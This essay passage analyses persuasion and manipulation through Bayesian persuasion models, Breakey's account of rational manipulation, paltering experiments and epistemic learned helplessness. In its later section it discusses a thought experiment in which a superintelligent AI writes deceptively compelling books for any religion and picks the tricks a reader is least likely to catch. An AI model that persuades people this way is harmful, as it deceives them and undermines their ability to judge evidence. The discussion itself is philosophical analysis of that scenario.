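The prosecutor may also be slightly wrong about what the judge wants. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that such an error almost always does the persuader little harm. The paper's exception is a job candidate who chooses her own referees and wants a long-term contract. Even if the recruiter were certain that she was qualified, he would be almost indifferent between a long-term and a short-term contract. If he slightly prefers the short-term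 contract, no reference can get her the long-term one. On a scale where a long-term contract is worth 1, her prospects fall from 0.5 to less than 0.1.

Extra information is a more serious threat. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge at exactly 50% would benefit from even a little more evidence. Suppose she has her own independent check that is right 60% of the time. After a flag, the check moves her to either 60% or 40%, so she now acquits half of the flagged defendants and the prosecutor gets only 30 convictions. He would do better to flag 20 innocent people instead of 30. A flagged defendant is then 60% likely to be guilty, and even if her check points to innocence, her credence falls only to 50%, so she convicts all 50 flagged defendants. She is right about 80 defendants in 100, up from 70 without the check. Her check no longer changes any verdict, but it led the prosecutor to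 choose a better test. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) builds in this kind of caution by having the persuader judge every test by how it would fare if more information leaked out and the listener resolved ties against the persuader.

There is less evidence about how real people behave. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied how firmly senders could commit in a laboratory experiment with two possible facts and two possible acts. In theory, commitment should make a sender more informative if he could otherwise lie, since nobody would believe him without it. It should make him less informative if he can only hide the truth, since unravelling would otherwise force him to reveal everything. Participants responded in both predicted directions, although some senders paid too little attention to commitment. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes the empirical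 literature outside the laboratory as quite sparse. One difficulty is that researchers often don't know what a real persuader wants, and the paper proposes a test of the theory that doesn't require them to know.

### Whether the judge has been manipulated

People usually think manipulation involves faulty reasoning or a misleading impression, and on that view the prosecutor has not manipulated the judge. The judge knew what the test was, how often it would flag an innocent person and why the prosecutor chose it. She drew the right conclusion from each result, and by her own standards she is no worse off than if he had done nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms real listeners, those listeners may not be fully rational.

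One can also argue that the prosecutor did manipulate the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the persuader as choosing information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". In their model, the prosecutor could have run a perfect test as easily as a bad one. He picked the bad one so that she could not tell 30 innocent defendants from 30 guilty ones and would convict all 60. He deliberately kept her ignorant of something she wanted to know and could easily have learned, though he did not interfere with her reasoning. The innocent defendants suffer most from this, and they had no say in the choice of test.

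The first answer is right about the judge's beliefs, which contain no error. The complaint in the second answer is about the prosecutor's power to decide what the judge can find out, and a duty to report results does not limit that power. A commitment by the judge would limit it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a listener who can bind herself in advance can sometimes force full disclosure. If the judge could commit to acquitting anyone whose guilt was not certain, the prosecutor would have to choose the perfect test, and the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants.

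## An advocate who hides evidence he thinks misleading

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge knows it. Other persuaders believe what they argue for but are less open about how they choose their evidence. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks they would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she tells him is true, and she believes her conclusion is too.

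Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of some true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention this information, because she fears it would mislead him into rejecting the thesis.
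5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

The second condition separates Anna from the hired arguer with the two boxes, who would have spoken for either owner. The other conditions exclude many ordinary omissions. If Anna skips the facts only to keep a red herring out of the discussion, she isn't leaving them out to win Bob over. If she has ten minutes and spends them on what she considers her best points, she isn't suppressing anything, though this excuse is weaker in a long conversation. Burying the facts in small print so that Bob will miss them counts as suppressing them.

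The fifth condition depends on the setting. Jurors know that court rules keep some evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Buyers expect a salesman to present only the case for his product. In a quarrel, each side can see that the other just wants to win. Nobody expects a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories. Speakers in these settings can leave things out without rationally manipulating anyone, though Breakey doesn't claim that every omission outside his definition is acceptable.

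Breakey's harder examples involve mixed expectations. A doctor recommending a treatment speaks as a medical expert, which might justify leaving out worries she considers unscientific. But she also needs the patient's informed consent, so the patient may expect to hear anything she thinks would matter to him. A car salesman's best friend may expect frankness from him, while the salesman thinks he is just doing his job. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible in such cases even if the speaker considers her role obvious.

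### Whether Anna is a manipulator

Breakey calls Anna's conduct "manipulation" because she steers Bob's thinking skilfully and without his noticing. Not all philosophers would agree. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

In the most literal sense, bypassing reason means influencing people without engaging their reasoning at all, as many imagine subliminal advertising does. Anna doesn't do this, because Bob reasons consciously from what she tells him. But Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Anna's omission fits that definition. Critics object that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative although everyone notices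 them. If they are right, the definition leaves out some kinds of manipulation, but that gives no reason to think Anna's omission isn't manipulative.

She doesn't pressure Bob, since she doesn't threaten to sulk or end the friendship if he disagrees. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure say only that some manipulation works this way, so they could still call her a manipulator for other reasons.

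The most revealing test is the trickery account in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Anna thinks her thesis is true, so by her own standards she isn't trying to give Bob a faulty belief about abortion. Jason Hanna and others would judge by the facts instead of the influencer's opinion, so for them it matters whether her thesis is true.

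But Bob may also come to believe that Anna has told him everything she knows that he would consider important. If she intends this, she is trying to give him a belief she knows is false, so on Noggle's account she is manipulating him, whatever the truth about abortion.

According to Michael Klenk's 2022 account, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for that person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. Anna does care. She chose her arguments because she thinks they are good reasons, and left out the facts because she thinks they would distract Bob from those reasons. So she probably isn't a manipulator in Klenk's sense, though she would be if she had picked whatever worked on Bob.

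In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen suspects that no definition can capture manipulation, and instead lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative. Anna's influence has several of them: it isn't transparent, it depends on predicting how Bob thinks, and it isn't what he would expect in a friendly discussion. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. If so, the important question is whether Bob was entitled to hear the facts.

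### Manipulating with good arguments

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that a manipulator need not bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities, contrary to the view he says most philosophers have held. In a 2018 paper he defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which a speaker can exert while leaving the listener's reasoning intact.

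Suppose a politician cares only about winning. Her polls show that local voters respond to sound arguments for a flood barrier, so she gives them sound arguments, but she would have used nonsense if it had polled better. The voters reason well and reach a justified conclusion. On Gorin's definition, she may still have manipulated them, because her arguments are good only by coincidence. Claudia Mills similarly writes that a manipulator treats reasons as tools, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one.

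One reply is that the politician is cynical but has manipulated nobody, because nothing went wrong in the voters' thinking. Hanna's definition supports this reply, since it requires the influence to make the target's deliberation worse. So does Noggle's more recent definition, on which manipulators induce mistakes. Gorin's definition also leaves open which reasons the influence must track. Anna's influence tracks reasons as she sees them, because she wouldn't defend the thesis if she thought the evidence was against it, but not as Bob sees them, because she withholds evidence he would count as a reason.

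The word makes little difference to the voters, who can weigh the arguments for the barrier on their merits. The politician's support adds no evidence, because it follows the polls. Anna's belief in her thesis is some evidence for it, provided she has good judgement.

### Lying, omitting and paltering

Many people who do intend to deceive also avoid saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three ways of misleading someone. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but the owner expects them to be flat next year. If a buyer asks about next year and she predicts growth, she lies by commission. If the buyer remarks that sales will surely keep growing and she says nothing, she lies by omission, although many philosophers wouldn't call this a lie. If he asks about next year and she replies that sales have grown consistently for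 ten years, she palters, which means using a true statement to create a false impression.

Their best-known example is President Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. This was true because he used the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth at most $44 million for ordinary housing but over $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the sellers asked about those plans, the buyer told some the truth and falsely told others that the land would be used for housing. The buyer gave the rest a palter, a true but misleading statement: "We have only ever developed residential property before."

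| | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who thought the buyer planned commercial development | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest price they would accept | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Buyer's honesty from 1 to 7, rated after sellers learned the truth | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers about as well as the lie did. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 80.

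In an online version, 98 pairs negotiated over a similar property. Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly, though a fifth of the second group paltered anyway. Among pairs who reached a deal, buyers told to palter made about $1.6 million more. But 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for the others, and with these failures included, average profits were almost equal. Buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8.

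People also seem readier to palter than to lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could admit the breakdowns or say that there had never been any problems, and 55% chose the lie. The others could admit the breakdowns or say that the car drove smoothly and had started in extreme cold the week before. Of these, 71% chose to palter, even though it gave them only a 60% chance of a sale, while the lie gave the first group 80%. In another experiment, people who imagined paltering about a car's engine judged themselves more harshly if the buyer had asked directly about the engine.

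Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives. 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies that often. This result needs more caution than those of the paper's other studies. Francesca Gino, a co-author, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors state that she was involved in collecting data for this survey but not for the other studies. The fourth says he doesn't know.

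A wary seller could have treated the buyer's palter as evidence of commercial development. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the buyer plans it. Buyers who plan housing would usually say so, and 10% of them would talk about nothing but their firm's history, while 60% of those who plan commercial development would give that evasive answer. The answer therefore favors commercial development by a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1, and her credence should rise from 20% to 60%. Nearly all the sellers in the experiment drew the opposite conclusion.

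Unlike the palterer, who wants the seller to believe something false, Anna wants Bob to believe something she thinks is true. But if she presents her case as complete, she is also paltering, because she is trying to mislead Bob about the evidence, though not about abortion itself.

### Whether Bob has been wronged

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob by disrespecting his autonomy. Bob agreed to a discussion in which he could judge all the evidence he considers relevant, and her strategy works only if he doesn't know about it. She also replaces his reasoning with her own because she assumes he can't be trusted with the facts. People value making up their own minds, not just getting the right answer, so even a true belief is less Bob's own if Anna led him to it by hiding evidence.

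Her obvious defence is that Bob is better off with a true belief. Breakey replies that good consequences don't normally justify acting without someone's consent, except perhaps in rare emergencies. The benefit also may not last, because Bob hasn't learned why the thesis holds despite the hidden facts. When he meets them elsewhere, he may abandon the thesis and stop trusting Anna. Anna also can't be sure she is right. People tend to overrate their own rationality, and by hiding the facts she loses the chance for Bob to correct her.

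Breakey does allow parents and teachers to hold back facts that would mislead a child. Children have a weaker claim to autonomy, and a good education should eventually let them judge for themselves whether their teachers chose well.

Breakey is less willing to make an exception for experts. In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John argued that climate scientists should sometimes conceal how science works. Most people have an idealised picture of science, so when they learn about normal practices such as excluding some data, they wrongly doubt the results. This happened after someone stole and published climate scientists' emails in 2009. John concluded that what scientists tell the public should depend on what serves the public's interest in knowing the truth. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as things to manage. Public rules give lawyers the right to withhold information, whereas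 John's scientists would withhold it secretly.

Breakey's appeal to consent is the most persuasive part of his argument, because it applies even if Anna is right about everything. She could avoid wronging Bob by telling him that she is leaving out some facts she considers misleading, so that he can decide whether to ask for them.

### Whether Bob should believe less

Even if Anna has wronged Bob, it doesn't follow that he should be less confident in her thesis. That depends partly on what the hidden facts really show.

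A fact can mislead Bob in two ways. He may take it as evidence against the thesis when it isn't, or it may be real evidence that points away from the truth, like an innocent man's fingerprints at a crime scene. Suppose Bob starts at 50%, and everything except the hidden fact favours the thesis by 9 to 1, so Anna's case takes him to 90%. If the hidden fact isn't evidence, 90% is right, and hearing the fact might have moved him away from it. If the fact is real evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 3, someone who had all the evidence would be at 75%. The thesis may still be true and justified, but Anna has made Bob more confident than her own evidence warrants.

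If Anna is certain of her thesis, she will find it hard to respect this distinction, because she must think that any evidence against the thesis is misleading. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the related puzzle that someone who knows a claim is true could apparently resolve to ignore all future evidence against it. Harman answered that the person might no longer know the claim is true after getting the new evidence. Likewise, if being sure of a thesis were enough to justify hiding misleading evidence, Anna could hide every fact against hers.

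Suppose Bob realises that Anna may be leaving things out. Her belief in the thesis can still help him, because it reflects all the evidence she has, including any facts she is hiding. If she gets such questions right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, learning what she believes should raise his confidence in the thesis from 50% to 80%. If she could have found three good arguments for whichever side she believed, hearing three should not raise his confidence further. If he counted each as separate evidence favouring the thesis 2 to 1, he would wrongly go from 80% to 97%. On abortion, where many well-informed people disagree, her opinion is probably much weaker evidence.

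Bob must also avoid the genetic fallacy, which is dismissing a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was no reason to reject the idea, because chemists could test it. Similarly, Bob would commit the fallacy if he rejected one of Anna's arguments because she is pro-choice, when he could examine the argument itself.

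A listener isn't making an error if he gives an advocate's case as a whole less weight because she chose what to include. He can't learn what she left out by examining what she said, however carefully he does it. But her control over the evidence doesn't show that her thesis is false, so it shouldn't make him less confident in the thesis than he was before she spoke, unless her arguments were weaker than he would have expected.

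If he later discovers the hidden facts, he should weigh them for himself and be less confident that Anna tells him the relevant facts she knows on other subjects. He may be angry with her, but his anger isn't evidence about abortion.

### When listeners expect suppression

Bob has the strongest complaint against Anna if he has no reason to expect her to hide evidence, but then he also has no reason to discount what she tells him. A buyer expects a salesman to leave things out, so he has strong reason to doubt the salesman's claims and little to complain about. A speaker can therefore wrong a listener most when the listener is most convinced, and may not have wronged a sceptical listener.

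The fifth condition also seems to excuse speakers if enough of them behave badly. Once everyone hides awkward facts, listeners have a compelling reason to expect it, so by Breakey's definition nobody is rationally manipulating anyone. But honest speakers are then worse off because of what the others do.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that a speaker knows of a fact he would consider important evidence against her thesis. He would be 80% confident in the thesis if there were no such fact, and 40% if there were. Honest speakers always mention such a fact, and the others never do. If this speaker mentions none, his credences should be:

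| Share of speakers who would hide the fact | Bob's credence that she knows of one | Bob's credence in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 4% | 78% |
| 50% | 18% | 73% |
| All | 30% | 68% |

An honest speaker who knows of no such fact says the same thing in each case, but Bob may be up to 12 percentage points less confident in her thesis because of how other speakers behave. John's proposal carries a similar risk for scientists. If the public learned that scientists conceal facts for its own good, it would find even a scientist with nothing to conceal less reassuring.

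An honest speaker can regain Bob's confidence by accepting an obligation to disclose adverse facts, if Bob believes that she will keep it. Once some speakers accept this obligation, Bob has more reason to suspect those who don't, just as buyers have reason to suspect sellers who could prove their product's quality but don't.

The obligation is less attractive to Anna, who would have to mention the facts and explain why she thinks they don't matter. Suppose Bob ends at 80% if he accepts her explanation and at 40% if he doesn't. If he expects every speaker to hide such facts, her silence leaves him at 68%, so she does better on average by mentioning them if she has more than a 70% chance of convincing him. If he trusts her completely, her silence leaves him at 80%, so mentioning the facts can't help her and may hurt her.

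## A library written by a superhuman persuader

Anna argues only for what she believes, so Bob learns something just from her support for a thesis. He would learn nothing from the support of a persuader who would argue equally well for any conclusion. *On self-deception*, a LessWrong post by the user "irrational", imagines such a persuader with superhuman ability.

A superintelligent AI can make a false argument hard to fault in ways no human has thought of. A reader asks it for a library of books on religion, one arguing for Zoroastrianism, one for Christianity, one for atheism and so on. The AI must write each book so that this particular reader will very likely come to believe its conclusion, even though she starts out sceptical and knows the AI is manipulating her. She rolls dice to choose a book, gets the one on Zoroastrianism and reads it to the end. She now believes in Ahura Mazda,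 the Zoroastrian god.

The author was arguing against Yudkowsky, who doubted that people can deliberately make themselves believe something they know is wrong. The story also raises the question of what the reader should believe after finishing a book she cannot fault.

### The convert's replies

A sceptical friend points out to the convert that the AI wrote the book to convince her whether or not its conclusion is true. The convert says that she allowed for this. She had thought it very unlikely that she would ever believe in Zoroastrianism, but she found the evidence strong enough to overcome her doubts.

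When he objects that the book is one-sided, she replies that she once read a book about Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic unrelated to Gödel's argument for God. That book's author also started from the conclusion, wrote everything to support it and left out the philosophical objections, yet the theorem is true.

She adds that one book in the library very probably argues for the truth, and may do so without any tricks. She thinks she was lucky enough to get that book, just as some people are lucky enough to win the lottery. She admits that if the dice had given her a book about Zeus, she would now believe in Zeus, but she says she would be wrong.

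Her most ingenious reply is that Ahura Mazda, if he exists, may have made the dice land on his own book because he wants her as a worshipper. She was therefore more likely to get that book if Zoroastrianism is true.

### Why her conviction is not evidence

The main answer, from one commenter on the post, is that if the reader expected the book to be extremely compelling whether or not Zoroastrianism is true, finding it compelling should not change her credence. The likelihood ratio is 1, so if she gave Zoroastrianism 1% before reading, she should give it 1% afterwards.

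Another commenter compares the AI to a servant. A coin is either fair or lands heads twice as often as tails. Its owner tells her servant to toss it a million times, write down the results and pick out a sequence that is 1.58 times as probable if the coin is biased as if it is fair. He brings her "heads, heads, tails, heads", which has the required ratio because its probability is 8/81 for the biased coin and 1/16 for the fair one. Suppose the owner's credence that the coin is biased started at 50%. If she had watched just four tosses come up this way, it should have risen to 61%. But the servant was almost certain to find such a sequence in a million tosses whether or not the coin was biased, so her credence should stay at 50%. She has learned which sequence he picked, when he could have brought her "tails, heads, heads, heads" instead, but nothing about the bias.

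The servant could only filter the evidence, whereas the AI can also invent arguments. The book on Gödel's theorem was one-sided too, but its author could not easily have written an equally convincing proof of a false theorem, because competent readers can check a proof step by step. By assumption, the AI could have written an equally convincing book for a false religion.

A lottery winner has evidence that the losers lack. Suppose there are a million tickets, and the chance that a newspaper wrongly prints a particular losing number as the winner is one in a hundred million. Someone who sees her own number in the paper should give odds of about 100 to 1 that she has won. A reader converted by one of the library's books has no comparable evidence. If twenty readers each took a different book, and no two of the books could both be right, all twenty readers would probably be convinced and at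 least nineteen would be wrong.

The reply about the dice is better. Suppose the library has twenty books, and that if Ahura Mazda exists there is a 10% chance that he controls the dice. The convert would get the Zoroastrian book 14.5% of the time if Zoroastrianism is true and about 5% of the time if it is false, so getting it should raise her credence from 1% to about 3%. The author agrees that the dice are only slight evidence when the prior is low. They also give her no reason to trust the book, since she knew how they had landed before she opened it. She should estimate the chance of divine interference from what she believed before reading, because the book may have changed her mind about that too.

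### A duty to argue soundly for the truth

The friend suggests that even the book arguing for the true religion might use tricks. The convert asks why the AI would do that, since a valid argument is the best way to show that a claim is true, and someone might uncover a trick. A commenter called her question an argument from ignorance. It is a weak argument because she is guessing at the methods of something far cleverer than she is. The AI also had a reason to use a trick, since its task was to convince her and a trick might do that better than a long, dull proof.

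The author replied that the question was only rhetorical, and later dealt with the problem by requiring the AI to use as few tricks as possible and to argue for every true conclusion in an entirely valid way. "Valid" has to mean "sound" here, because otherwise the AI could follow the rule while arguing validly from false premises.

The author argues that if only one of the religions can be true, the probability that a book is valid equals the probability that its religion is true. Since this is more than zero, he thinks the reader cannot insist, before reading the book, that her credence should stay where it was, but this doesn't follow. If she gives Zoroastrianism a 1% chance of being true, she must also give its book a 1% chance of being sound. If 1,000 books were written under this rule, ten of them for true conclusions, those ten would be sound and the other 990 would contain tricks.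 If she couldn't tell a trick from a proof, all 1,000 would convince her, and only 1% of them would be right.

Her credence should rise only if she had some chance of catching a trick. Suppose she would notice something wrong in half of the books that contain tricks, and would never mistake a sound step for a trick. If she finds nothing wrong, her book is one of the ten sound ones or one of the 495 whose tricks she would miss, so her credence should be about 2%. In general, if her prior is p and her chance of catching a false book is d, her credence after finding nothing wrong should be

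p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

| Chance that she would catch a false book | Credence after she finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

The AI has the same duty in every row, but the duty helps her only as far as she can tell a sound book from a false one.

The rule about using as few tricks as possible may even hurt the reader. If a false book needed ten tricks and she had a 50% chance of catching each one independently, she would miss all ten only once in 1,024 times. Finding none would then raise her confidence that the book is true to about 91%. But an AI that has to minimize tricks might need only one, and finding none would then leave her confidence at 2%. The AI could also choose the trick she was least likely to notice, so her record of catching human authors' tricks is a poor guide to whether she would catch the AI's.

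The author also argues that even a very intelligent AI would find a true claim easier to defend. But a small advantage would make little difference. If the book would convince her 99.9% of the time when its conclusion is true and 99% of the time when it is false, being convinced should leave her credence almost exactly at 1%. If she isn't convinced, her credence should drop to about 0.1%, because the book is ten times as likely to fail when its conclusion is false.

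### New arguments in the book

The convert can object that the book contained arguments she had never considered. The author asks what she should do after reading a first chapter that presents some real evidence. It seems that she must raise her credence, then raise it again after the second chapter, and so on until she is nearly certain or stops for some reason.

The commenter with the servant replies that these arguments support Zoroastrianism only by showing that there are compelling arguments for it, which she already knew. For each one, she should expect an equally compelling argument on the other side. So her credence should stay at 1% however many chapters she reads.

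Another commenter imagines that the Zoroastrian book refutes a plausible premise that all the other books rely on. The reader would seem to have learned that the other books are weaker than she thought. But the books are supposed to be equally persuasive. If the others had no answer to the refutation, anyone who read the whole library would end up a Zoroastrian, whatever the order. So the reader should suspect that the other books don't need the premise or have a good answer to the refutation.

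Real people can still learn from a valid argument, as Einstein did when he worked out that his theory explained Mercury's orbit. If the reader could reliably check the AI's argument, she could learn from it too. An example from the philosopher David Christensen, which Fantl discusses, shows why the reader can't rely on an argument merely because it is sound. Someone correctly solves a logic puzzle, whose facts entail her answer, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. She is one of the 20% it doesn't affect, but she doesn't know that, so she should become much less confident in her answer. Similarly, even if the dice gave the convert the one sound book in the library, she has good reason to distrust her judgement that it is sound.

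### Evidence of evidence

One commenter doubted that a reader who knows in advance that a book contains strong evidence has already taken that evidence into account. He cited the philosopher Branden Fitelson's criticism of Richard Feldman's slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2012) gives counterexamples to several versions of the slogan.

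In one example, someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, and John knows which card it is. Jim learns only that it is black. This doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, so Jim has evidence that John knows it is the ace of spades, which would be conclusive evidence that it is an ace. But the probability that the card is an ace is still 1/13, because two of the 26 black cards are aces.

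If Jim then learned that the card was the ace of spades, he would be certain that it was an ace. The commenter wondered why reading the Zoroastrian book shouldn't have a similar effect, but he noticed a difference himself. Jim can now rule out all the other cards, while a reader of the Zoroastrian book should still expect the other books to contain equally strong arguments. Jim would be in the same position as the reader if a conjuror could make any card look like the ace of spades, and he should then learn nothing about the card from seeing what looks like an ace.

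Philosophers still disagree about the slogan. According to Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, Juan Comesaña and Eyal Tal showed that the version Feldman actually endorses escapes Fitelson's counterexamples, but only because it is trivially true. They proposed another version, which Moretti argues is false.

*Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* defends the slogan under a condition called screening-off. In the card example, the condition requires that the card's colour make no further difference to the probability of an ace once Jim knows whether the card is the ace of spades. The condition fails because a card other than the ace of spades has a 1 in 25 chance of being an ace if it is black and a 1 in 13 chance if it is red.

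The main answer to the convert requires only that the book would have been just as convincing if its conclusion were false, so it doesn't depend on any version of the slogan.

### A book better than she expected

A reader who expects a compelling book might still find this one more compelling than she had imagined. The author suggests that the AI could predict how much she plans to discount its arguments and write a book that overcomes the discount. But if she knows the AI can do this, she should expect it. By conservation of expected evidence, she cannot plan to be surprised in a particular direction. If she has simply underestimated the AI, one commenter says, she is deceived by her own false belief about its ability. She couldn't underestimate it on purpose, because she would know she was doing so.

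Even if the book surprises her, she may learn more from it about the AI than about Zoroastrianism. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI can write an overwhelming book for any conclusion, and a 50% chance that it can do so for only 10% of true conclusions and 5% of false ones. If she knew that the AI had the more limited ability, finding the book overwhelming should double her credence in Zoroastrianism from 1% to about 2%. Since she doesn't know this, it should rise only to about 1.05%, while her credence that the AI can write such a book for anything should rise from 50% to 95%. Another commenter concludes that it is better to hear the same evidence from a child than from an orator.

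### Epistemic learned helplessness

A human persuader can create a similar problem for a listener who knows little about the subject. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them.

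After several more rounds, Alexander started reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone now gives him a good argument that the professors are badly wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

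He calls this habit epistemic learned helplessness, and says it is the correct Bayesian response when false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones. This repeats the main answer to the convert. He goes too far in saying he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument was right, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a small credence unchanged rather than reducing it to zero.

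Alexander trusts his own reason in most matters, but he thinks most people need this defence much more widely, because otherwise swindlers and politicians could talk them into anything. He also thinks doctors are right to ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them, since many turn out to be wrong. A law student who commented on the essay had been researching the history of eugenics and found that its supporters had very convincing arguments. When the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student admits that Butler may have been right only by luck.

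The habit also protects false beliefs. Someone who grew up among people who believe in astrology will find the claim that it doesn't work strange, and she will refuse to be argued into accepting it. Alexander says people who never develop the habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

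Suppose there are convincing arguments for 1,000 strange claims about ancient history, and ten of the claims are true. A layperson who rejects them all will be wrong about ten, while one who believes them all will be wrong about 990. But if historians rejected them all too, nobody would discover which ten are true. Rejecting all such claims therefore suits a layperson best when some experts, who can tell good arguments in their field from bad ones, don't do the same.

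### The dogmatism paradox

The convert refuses to read the book on atheism because she says it is misleading, though she admits it would make her an atheist again. Her reasoning resembles Kripke's dogmatism paradox, in which someone who knows something seems entitled to ignore all future evidence against it. According to Fantl, Harman's reply that new evidence can destroy the knowledge is now standard.

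The reply also works in terms of credence. In Harman's example, someone knows that Tom stole a book. Suppose she is 99% sure that he did, and then an apparently honest witness says that Tom was abroad. This testimony is twenty times as likely if Tom is innocent as if he is guilty, so her credence in his guilt should fall to about 83%.

Before the witness appeared, she should have thought that if someone like him came forward, there would be only an 83% chance that he was misleading her. To ignore him and keep her 99% confidence, she would have needed to be 99% sure that such a witness would be wrong.

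The library is different, because the AI can write a compelling book for atheism whether or not there is a god. The convert is right that the atheism book should not change her mind, but the same is true of the book on Zoroastrianism. When her friend urges her to read the atheism book and become normal again, he is asking her to undo one manipulation with another. If she could still reason properly, she would ignore both books and go back to 1%.

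### Fantl's case for holding firm

Fantl thinks people can often keep their beliefs in less extreme cases. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone if she has spent a reasonable amount of time on it, finds every step compelling and has at most a vague idea of where it might go wrong. A trick proof that 1 equals 0 can be apparently flawless for someone who hasn't noticed that one step divides by zero.

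Fantl's argument has two main premises. The first, the Principle of Modesty, applies when a non-expert knows that a controversial claim is true. Clever people on the other side are looking for convincing arguments, and many of these will use methods she cannot judge, so one of them could easily seem flawless to her. The second premise is that if she had good enough reason for her belief when such an argument could easily exist, she will sometimes still have good enough reason after she meets one. He concludes that she can sometimes keep her knowledge without finding the flaw. He accepts that she won't always keep it, especially if she had only just enough support to know the claim before she met the argument.

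He compares arguments to coin tosses. One head is hardly any evidence that a coin favours heads, because a fair coin often lands heads too, but a thousand heads in a row is strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an argument is misleading, given that it seems flawless, is

P(seems flawless if misleading) × P(misleading) / P(seems flawless).

Suppose an amateur and an expert are each 95% sure that an argument is misleading, and a sound argument would seem flawless to either of them 90% of the time. A misleading one would seem flawless to the amateur 80% of the time but to the expert only 5% of the time. If neither can find a flaw, the amateur should still be about 94% sure that the argument is misleading, while the expert should drop to about 51%. So the amateur can stay confident that the argument is misleading because she is bad at judging such arguments. Fantl doesn't deny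 that experts are generally more reliable.

Fantl argues that she can distrust her judgement of the argument against her belief without also distrusting her judgement of the reasons for it, because people judge some kinds of evidence better than others. She can keep her belief if she judges the evidence for it well and the evidence in the counterargument badly. Fantl also warns that finding a flaw in a counterargument sometimes gives people little reason to become more confident. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, may lead them to find flaws in sound arguments too.

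Nathan Ballantyne is less optimistic. In an example of his that Fantl discusses, someone formed careful opinions about economics fifteen years ago and has read nothing on the subject since. A quick search turns up hundreds of articles and books she has never seen. Ballantyne thinks such a person can rarely keep her old opinions rationally, even if she still finds her reasons convincing. In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne (2024) also questions whether being an amateur really makes it easier to keep one's knowledge, and asks whether there is a better account of open-mindedness than Fantl's. Fantl replies to both points in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* and still holds that being open-minded means being willing to change one's mind.

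*Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* (2020) treats open-mindedness as a remedy for confirmation bias, in response to the worry that an open-minded person may lose true beliefs. On this view, someone who tends to explain away every objection needs to be more open-minded. The library's reader has the opposite problem, since the AI can persuade her of anything.

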